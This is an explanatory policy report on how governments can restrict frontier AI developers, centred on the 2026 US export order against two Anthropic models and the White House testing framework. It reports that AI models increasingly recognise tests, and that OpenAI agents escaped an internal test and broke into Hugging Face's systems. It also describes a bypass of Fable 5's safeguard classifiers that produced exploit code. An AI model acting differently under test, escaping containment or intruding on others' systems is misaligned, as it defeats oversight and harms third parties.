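# Government discretion to restrict AI companies: the powers available, the precedents and the cost of uncertainty

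## What can a government restrict, and what does discretion mean?

Governments can restrict the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models by demanding information, requiring tests, or delaying or forbidding a product. They can also ask a company to hold back and leave it to guess what would happen if it refused. Some of these powers leave officials almost no choice about when to act, and others leave them a great deal. Discretion is an official's freedom to decide whether, when and how to act, within limits set by law. In June 2026, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026), the United States ordered the company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. It used an export-control power because no statute written for AI gave it the authority.

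Much of the difficulty is timing. A government would ideally tie its rules to specific dangerous abilities, but people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, as Belfield notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Testing is only a partial solution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until the public has the model. Developers can also discover problems late. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own) found a way out of an internal test in July 2026. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion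 to its own agents.

A rule written before anyone knew of a danger may therefore miss it, or arrive too late. A broad power to act on new dangers as they emerge could help, but officials could abuse it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access to a new model and refuses the other's, or that holds back one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family has invested. The Cato Institute (2026) predicts that an approval agency for AI would punish politically disfavoured companies. Neither describes abuse that has already happened. The Center for American Progress still wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, provided that it comes with public disclosure and judicial review, in which a court examines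 whether an official acted within the law.

### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The capability required rises as the technology improves, which is awkward for a statute, so lawmakers often set a threshold for the amount of computing used in training instead. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

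A fixed computing threshold becomes a less accurate measure of capability over time. Barnett, in *The Closing Window* (2026), cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^25 in a year at the slow rate, or under 2 × 10^24 at the fast one, and either training run would fall below the law's threshold. Barnett concludes that a threshold meant to prevent dangerous models must come down over time. Belfield expects thresholds to go up, so that they keep covering only a few of the largest systems. Both can be right, because the two thresholds have different aims. A legislature has to know whether it wants its threshold to follow the leading companies, in which case it should rise, or a particular danger, in which case it should fall.

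Training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, and whoever has the weights can run the model. Barnett estimates that the weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Most people have hosted access to AI models, meaning that they use them over the internet, through an application or a programming interface, while the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. The operator can then filter requests, cut off a user or repair a fault for everyone at once. A developer that publishes the weights for download gives up these controls.

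### Where a restriction can take effect

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists several dozen possible interventions, from inspecting chip factories to tracking researchers. Six points of control are enough for most purposes.

| Point of control | What a government restricts | What it can undo later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Sale, location or use of the hardware | It can lift a limit easily; it can hardly gather up chips that have spread |
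| Training | The size or purpose of a training run | It can let a blocked run start later; it cannot prove that every copy of a finished model is gone |
| Internal use | What a company's own staff and systems do with a model | It can stop the use; the company keeps what it learned or built |
| Release | When and on what terms outsiders get the model | It can reverse a hosted release |
| Access by particular users | Who may use a hosted model, and for what | It can cut and restore access |
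| Publication of weights | Whether anyone may download the model | It cannot recall copies |

Hardware appeals to regulators because few companies make it. Belfield counts between one and three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each good that nuclear exporters control. Barnett and colleagues judge that governments could track chip shipments with existing technology, but that there are no working prototypes yet of chips that securely report their location.

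Training is the last point at which restraint is comparatively easy. A run may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips, Barnett writes, but a few chips can run the finished model. Governments can't rely on deleting the model afterward, because training leaves copies and saved checkpoints on many machines and no one has a method for proving to a rival state that all of them are gone. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drawn up plans for halting AI development, so readers may discount the policy advice, but the difference in the number of chips needed to train and run a model doesn't depend on that advice.

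*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that companies will first use their most advanced AI systems internally. According to Kwon and Casper, in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), models used this way often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, and no customers or outside researchers are there to notice problems. Whether a law covers internal use can depend on a single word. SB 53 covers models that a company uses "extensively" for internal purposes but doesn't define the word, and a 2025 federal bill provided for enforcement only after a company released a system externally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* examined more than 20 legal texts and found that "deploy" could in most cases include internal use, though courts have not yet settled whether it does.

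Restrictions on particular users depend on whether the operator can tell users apart. In June 2026, Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so an order restricting foreigners' access caused everyone to lose access to the models.

Publishing a model's weights is the one release decision that nobody can reverse. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised limits on publication as one of the strongest safeguards available, yet *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds no clear mechanism for escalating to such limits. Without them, other controls are weaker too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed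 models were less than a year ahead of the best models with published weights. If so, withdrawing a hosted model restricts access to its capabilities for only a matter of months, unless someone also holds back the next comparable set of weights.

### Measures from lightest to heaviest

At each point of control a government can choose a milder or a harsher measure.

1. A demand for information obliges a company to report what it is building, how it protects it or what has gone wrong.
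2. A required test obliges the company or an outside evaluator to measure stated abilities and hand over the results.
3. A condition on access leaves the model in use but limits who may use it, for which tasks or how heavily.
4. A delay of release holds back a finished model until a set date or until the company fixes a stated problem.
5. A suspension switches off a model already in use, on the understanding that it may return.
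6. A withdrawal takes the model off the market with no such understanding.
7. Licensing forbids an activity until a government approves it, so the company must wait even if officials do nothing.
8. A ban on training forbids development itself, usually above a set amount of computing.
9. A public takeover puts the model, the company or all frontier training under state control.

The lower rungs, such as reporting requirements, already exist in some places. SB 53 requires companies to send the state periodic assessments of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to demand records from developers. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* sets out the legal basis.

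Higher up, most of the material consists of proposals. Belfield describes two forms of licensing, one in which regulators approve a large training run before it starts and one in which they approve a release after independent tests. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors as models and would have developers make their safety case before development begins. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) outlines chips that need a current cryptographic licence to perform certain work, so an authority could stop a developer by declining to renew the licence. If the chips needed the licence for all work, the authority could disable them remotely.

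A training ban would require many supporting measures. In Barnett's version, states would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would make the threshold obsolete, and let rival states check their compliance. At the most restrictive level, Belfield proposes a milder option than seizure, in which a partnership led by the United States and its allies would gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects.

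The ranking is rough. Waiting a week for a licence may hurt a company less than an indefinite suspension, and the same measure becomes more severe as customers depend more on a model. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a guide for developers on limiting models already in use, notes that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone had built much on either. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies rely on could endanger people.

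Governments also don't always use the powers they have, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares countries, scores having a power and using it separately. The heavier powers are rare even in written rules. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding requirement to stop something in seven. Only one of those provisions, Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, applies to general-purpose models themselves. It lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

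### One model, four legal forms

Officials' discretion depends more on a measure's legal form than on the measure itself. Suppose a company has offered a fictional model, Heron, through hosted access for six weeks. An outside researcher then shows that Heron can plan and carry out attacks on water plants' control software, which no earlier test had revealed. The government wants Heron switched off until the company fixes it.

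Under a fixed rule, lawmakers set the condition and the consequence in advance. Suppose the law requires a developer to suspend any model within 48 hours if it passes a listed test of its ability to attack infrastructure. If Heron passes, the company must suspend it. No official makes a choice, and the company can object only that the test was faulty or that the rule is unlawful. The advantage, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, is that rule-makers cannot easily target one actor with rules that bind everyone alike. But if Heron can attack water plants and the drafters listed only power grids, the rule doesn't require its developer to do anything, and an amendment could take a year.

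When a legislature delegates a power by statute, it names an agency, specifies what the agency must find before acting and lists the orders it may give. The agency asks Heron's developer for data, hears its reply, makes a finding and issues an order, perhaps after eight weeks. The company can argue its case before the agency restricts it and go to court afterwards. The agency has discretion, since it might decide that blocking one type of request is enough, but it must justify that choice using the facts and the statute.

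An emergency power usually rests on a statute too, but it lets the agency act first and hear the company later. The head of the agency can sign an order in the evening and have Heron shut down overnight. Perez finds stop orders that need no court's prior approval in almost every field of regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would rely on fixed safety standards, reserve an emergency power for threats that outpace them, and subject that power to prompt judicial review.

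Court review after the fact can offer limited protection. When the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, a court blocked the order because the department had treated every rig as equally dangerous. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. According to Perez, an appeals court then held that the injunction had applied only to the first order. If Heron's developer won in court, the government might likewise issue a better-reasoned second order, and the developer might not regain any customers.

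Informal pressure needs no legal power. A senior official phones the company's chief executive and asks the company to take Heron offline, and it does so within an hour. Formally, the company made the decision, so a court may have no order to examine, and Heron's users may never learn about the request. The company is free to refuse if it believes it can do so safely. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the Center for American Progress saw an implicit threat behind the request.

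If the developer had published Heron's weights on the first day, any of the four forms could still have shut down the company's own service, but every downloaded copy would have kept running. If the company had kept Heron for internal use, all four could have worked, but someone would first have had to tell the government that Heron existed.

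## What happened when the US restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and had switched both off for every customer by that Friday night. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it was offered only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 was the public version. Its protection depended heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a user who got past Fable 5's safeguards on a wide range of requests would have abilities that the company had reserved for those partners.

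Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, though the extent of the bypass is disputed. According to Anthropic, the method got the model to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with officials including the Treasury secretary, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026).

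Accounts conflict over what officials then asked Anthropic to do. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official says the government tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model, and that it refused. Anthropic mentions no such request in either of its public statements. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before the launch. These accounts are consistent if officials approved the model, then heard from Amazon and changed their minds, but not if the request to pause came before 9 June. Nobody has published the date of that request.

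The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. In a letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that "until further notice" the company needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. He threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties. He gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and officials had described their evidence to the company only orally.

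Anthropic complied but objected, arguing that one narrow bypass should not be enough to justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted that power to be exercised through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

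### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order restricted the use of both models by "foreign persons". Under the export rules, that means roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, along with organisations incorporated outside the United States. The order therefore applied to a Canadian engineer in Seattle, but it did not forbid Americans in the United States to use either model.

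A hosted service can't normally determine a user's nationality. An internet address gives only a rough location, and a payment card is not much more informative. The order took effect at once and every mistake risked a penalty, so Anthropic cut off everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), attributes the difficulty partly to the short notice. A delay of a few weeks might have let Anthropic verify some American customers and keep them connected, but foreign access would have stayed open in the meantime.

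The Commerce Department had given the industry little reason to prepare for such a check. Its export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), told a company in an advisory opinion on cloud computing that a provider of computing capacity did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

The order also shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could bar some of the researchers the company needed to fix the fault.

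### How the controls came off

Talks started almost immediately, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials nearly every day. On 15 June the national cyber director joined a session at the Commerce Department. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking for an end to the restrictions. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his authority and evidence in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

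Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 on 26 June, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. According to his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Naming organisations avoided the need to check individuals' nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

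Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. That order makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could reach the model. Mythos 5 was going to vetted organisations and Fable 5 to anyone with an account, so Fable 5 needed safeguards to prevent misuse that customer selection prevented for Mythos 5.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Between 12 and 30 June the company had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extraordinarily strong.

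Lutnick based his final letter on three commitments by Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists them from a Reuters report: the company would look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on release protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

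The June order covered two models, but to get them back Anthropic agreed to terms for future models, which matter more than its other commitments. It also promised early access for government evaluators, staff to work alongside them and computing power for government research. Anthropic might have offered some of this anyway, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years and says its commitments partly reflect that work. But it was in a weak position to negotiate with its two best models switched off, and Congress had not limited what officials could ask for in return.

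### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two provisions, each with its own conditions. The background is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control technology with both civilian and military uses ("dual-use" technology) through the Export Administration Regulations.

One provision was section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, on emerging technologies (text reproduced by FindLaw). Under subsection (a), the president and several departments identify emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security, through a process that must include a public comment period. Under subsection (b)(1), Commerce then controls the export of technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". It may use interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence.

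The statute therefore expressly allows a letter like Lutnick's, but only for technology that has been through the identification stage. The members of Congress asked whether Anthropic's models had gone through it. If they had not, this provision seems unlikely to support the order. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before, so no earlier case shows how much process the department thinks the law requires.

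The other was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which requires no identification stage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows the bureau to tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item the regulations cover, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. The regulation lists intelligence bodies in ten countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bureau reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic could have applied but had little reason to expect approval.

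Mayer Brown finds that the models' reported hacking abilities give the claimed risk some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using that risk to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. The government could answer that a Russian military intelligence officer would probably hide their name and location when signing up, and that a rule covering ten countries would be easy to evade through an eleventh. That is a fair reason for a wide order, but it doesn't obviously justify covering an Anthropic engineer with a French passport. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

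Both provisions let Commerce send an is-informed letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs an export licence for a stated activity. These letters appeal to officials because they are faster than writing a public rule first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, typically about sales to particular Chinese customers, and has often followed them with public restrictions. Anthropic's letter was broader, covering every foreign buyer of two products and part of the company's workforce.

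The bureau can also send these letters without approval from State, Defense and Energy, the departments that review export licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). He was describing is-informed letters in general, so his answer does not settle whether section 4817 required several agencies to identify the technology first.

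The last element is the deemed export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Under this rule, a company that hands secret chip designs to a Chinese engineer in California has exported them to China. An export rule could therefore apply to people who never left the country. The order is most doubtful on this element, because a deemed export requires a "release".

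### Is hosted access an export?

Few lawyers would doubt that Anthropic had exported something if it sent Fable 5's weights to Berlin. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control, and an Anthropic employee who works with them directly may well receive a release of technology. But an ordinary user in Berlin who sends the model a question gets back text and receives neither the weights nor the source code.

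For years Commerce told companies that this kind of remote use was not an export. Its 2009 opinion said that supplying computing capacity was outside the regulations, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found "no export of software" when customers ran programs on a US server without downloading them. A 2011 opinion, summarised in the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, said that foreign technicians who maintain cloud servers did not receive a deemed export of the customers' data, though they could receive one if they got access to other controlled technology. According to Mayer Brown, all three opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and companies had widely relied on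 them.

Commerce's later rules support the same reading. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical access to technology is not one either. The essay concludes that treating a prompt and its answer as a release of the model is a considerable stretch.

One of the respectable arguments on the other side concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can transfer the ability, access might amount to gradual release. The Harvard essay responds by comparing the answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The regulations exclude object code from deemed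 exports, even though an engineer can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because regulators deliberately wrote that exclusion for ordinary software, long before anyone could copy a model's abilities by questioning it.

A more promising theory treats the model's answers, rather than the model, as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. A working recipe for a controlled cyberweapon might meet that definition, and the model plainly releases its answer to whoever asked. The 2014 opinion allows for this theory, since officials noted that technology might be exported even when software was not. But Lutnick restricted the models rather than dangerous answers, and according to Mayer Brown he did not identify any controlled item for which the models were necessary.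 Under this theory, a ban on all access would also require a finding that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to hold back the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

Commerce may have been able to avoid this question by using a different power. The 2009 opinion warned that even a service outside the ordinary export rules could need a licence if the provider knew that it would directly assist certain weapons work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2021 rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, extended the restrictions on Americans' activities to cover support for foreign military intelligence, even when no controlled item is involved. As far as published accounts of the letter show, Lutnick did not rely on that power. It might have suited a hosted service better, but it would have been harder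 to use as a ban on every foreign user.

Congress was meanwhile considering whether to fill the gap. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would add a definition of remote access to the export statute. The definition would cover a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from somewhere else. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explained at the time that the bureau did not regard cloud services as exports. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, also said that existing export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", in a statement from the Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026). The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*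 (2026) was urging its passage on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline.

Courts tend to be wary of such evidence, since a bill passed by one chamber in 2026 can't establish what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes write bills to remove doubt rather than to create a power. Commerce's own opinions are the greater obstacle for the government. An agency can change its position, but Commerce appears to have done so in a private letter while leaving the old advice in place for everyone else.

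Lawyers first sounded more favourable partly because the letter was not yet public. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, but even then he thought it far from clear that remote use was an export. Mayer Brown and the Harvard essay, which had the text, both stress that Lutnick's order went far beyond earlier practice. Based on what is public, the order looks defensible as applied to staff who handle the weights, but weak as applied to ordinary users.

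### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed suit in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion is a US legal-technology company with employees in Canada. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows.

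Legion also argued that the models were "informational" material, a category that includes things like publications. Another statute protects such material, and Section 4817 does not let Commerce control it. A ruling on this point could have limited export controls on AI well beyond the Anthropic case.

The court never ruled because Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records. One of the Spencer Fane lawyers who had represented Legion said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, seven days after Legion sued. A government that withdraws a restriction this quickly may never have to defend it, and Commerce remains free to use the same theory again.

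### Precaution, overreach or retaliation?

The order can be defended as a precaution. Officials had reason to take Amazon's warning seriously, because Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from seeing its products shut down. An official also told Axios that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems. Combined with the fear of diversion, this gives the order a coherent rationale, since foreign intelligence services might use the bypass to attack American systems before anyone had repaired them. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, adds that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Uren criticizes the government's process but still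 thinks Anthropic dismissed the concern when it should have agreed to re-examine its safeguards.

Anthropic's test results are the main evidence against this reading. The company tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, on the one exploit that had been demonstrated, and all of them produced it. If those results are right, denying Fable 5 to Chinese military intelligence did not deprive it of any capability on that task. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only what Amazon reported, not what a determined attacker might have found by pushing the technique further. Anthropic also became less dismissive over time. On 12 June it described the discovery of a few minor, already known flaws, and it did not mention the exploit code until 30 June.

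Officials may have had better evidence. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When pressed on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in the department and pointed to CAISI. If Anthropic has reported CAISI's opinion correctly, his answer is awkward for the government, because CAISI thought well of the original safeguards too. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, or it may have judged the safeguards strong but the remaining risk still too high. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) says that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns. Neither body's assessment is public.

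The charge of overreach depends less on secret evidence. Even if the bypass was dangerous, Lutnick chose a worldwide restriction under a rule about ten countries' military intelligence, applied it to a kind of access that his department had said was not an export, and gave the company no time to separate the users he wanted to exclude from the rest. The eventual remedy was a better filter, which works the same way on Americans and foreigners. Officials might have obtained it with a narrower order or a deadline, although a deadline would look less attractive if Anthropic had refused a request, as Sacks claimed.

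The export order may have been retaliation, but the evidence for that is circumstantial. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Commerce reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, which is hard to explain if the abilities were the problem. On the other hand, the complaint came from Anthropic's own business partner, officials negotiated almost daily, and OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release at the government's request before the episode was over. Hegseth's satisfaction shows only his own view, and Lutnick made the decision. Hostility may have made officials quicker to choose a severe measure without being the reason they acted.

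Several documents could settle much of this. Neither Amazon's report nor any technical evaluation from before 12 June is public. Commerce has not published a finding identifying the models as an emerging technology under section 4817, or a record of when officials first contacted Anthropic and what they asked for. The press, not the department, made Lutnick's letters public. When a member of the House committee asked Kessler whether Jassy had contacted the White House before the order, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it.

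## Has voluntary testing in the United States become government approval?

No federal law requires American companies to get approval before releasing a frontier model. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order against Anthropic, President Trump set up a voluntary testing scheme and said it imposed no licensing requirement. By the end of that month, OpenAI was holding back a finished model at officials' request. Whether this amounts to government approval depends mostly on what consequences OpenAI would have faced for refusing. Anthropic is the only company that officials say refused such a request.

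### What the order provides

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending government computers and critical infrastructure, but Section 3 deals with frontier models. It required the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency) to build two things within 60 days, in consultation with White House and Commerce Department officials.

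One is a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The agencies use it to set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models meet that threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the order itself doesn't define the term. Because only cyber ability counts, the scheme would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

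The other is a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" who will get it early. If a model can find software flaws, both attackers and defenders can use it, so early access lets hospitals, banks and utilities repair their systems first.

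The order places the 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", not before public release as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes, and no clause limits how long the partners then have the model to themselves. Under the order, a developer could give a model to the NSA on 1 September, to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public at Christmas. An earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May, had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware. Cutting it to 30 days was a real concession to developers, but it limits only the delay before release to partners.

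The disclaimer, section 3(c), is also narrower than it looks. Agencies may not treat section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, but they can still use other laws, because section 5 preserves every power Congress has already given them, including export control. The June order against Anthropic therefore didn't contradict the text, though it fitted the spirit badly. Section 5 also denies everyone the right to go to court to enforce the order that contains the disclaimer, so a company that believed officials had turned the framework into a licence could not sue on the disclaimer alone.

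### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a limited group on 26 June, at the government's request, while Fable 5 was still offline. According to press reports, officials chose who got early access to GPT-5.6 and then cleared it for wide release in July.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, so OpenAI can't have been following a finished procedure. The reported choice of customers resembles the order's provision on trusted partners, but under that provision developers and officials select partners together. If officials had the final say over the list, they went further than the order. Clearance departs further still, because the order lets the government examine a model for a limited time but includes no approval step.

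The agencies completed the framework in August. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the free-market right, to Public Citizen, on the left. The next day, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not disclose information about it.

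Officials have good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A published benchmark would show foreign governments what the NSA worries about, and developers could train their models to score just under the threshold. The coalition accepts that some portions may have to stay confidential, but it wants to see the framework's standards, structure and operational details. Keeping those secret is harder to defend, since a foreign spy learns little from the length of a review or the job title of the person who ends it.

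The coalition also worries about competition. If the government has shared the framework only with the largest developers, small companies and those that publish their model weights have to guess at rules that their rivals can read.

### What a developer cannot find out

A developer without a copy of the framework has only the order to go on. It leaves large gaps.

| Question | What the order provides | What remains unknown |
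|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | A threshold of cyber ability; the NSA's director decides | The tests, the threshold and whether an update to an old model counts |
| How long does review last? | Up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners | When the 30 days start, whether officials can ask for more and how long the partner stage lasts |
| What counts as passing? | Nothing | Whether officials can object to a release, and on what grounds |
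| How does a company appeal? | No procedure, and no right enforceable in court | Whether anyone reviews a disputed decision |
| May foreign governments test the model too? | Nothing | Whether joining the framework rules this out |

Conner (2026) raises the last question in *The Many Open Questions*. It matters in practice because Britain runs its own tests on frontier models, and a developer that cooperates with one government could upset the other. Conner also asks who has the framework. A large developer may well know some of these answers already, and every developer can ask whether its own model is covered. But a company planning next year's training run would want the answers before it spends the money.

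The most revealing gap is the lack of a stated pass mark. The benchmark determines which models enter the process, but it has no stated role in deciding when they leave. Officials would not need a pass mark if they only wanted to inspect models, without a veto over them. But if they did clear GPT-5.6, they must have applied some standard, and the public does not know what it was.

### The Super Intelligence Force

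AI companies have also made promises separate from the framework. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord is broader than the June order because the risks it lists include biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity.

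The accord creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". The signatories left open turning the measures into law later.

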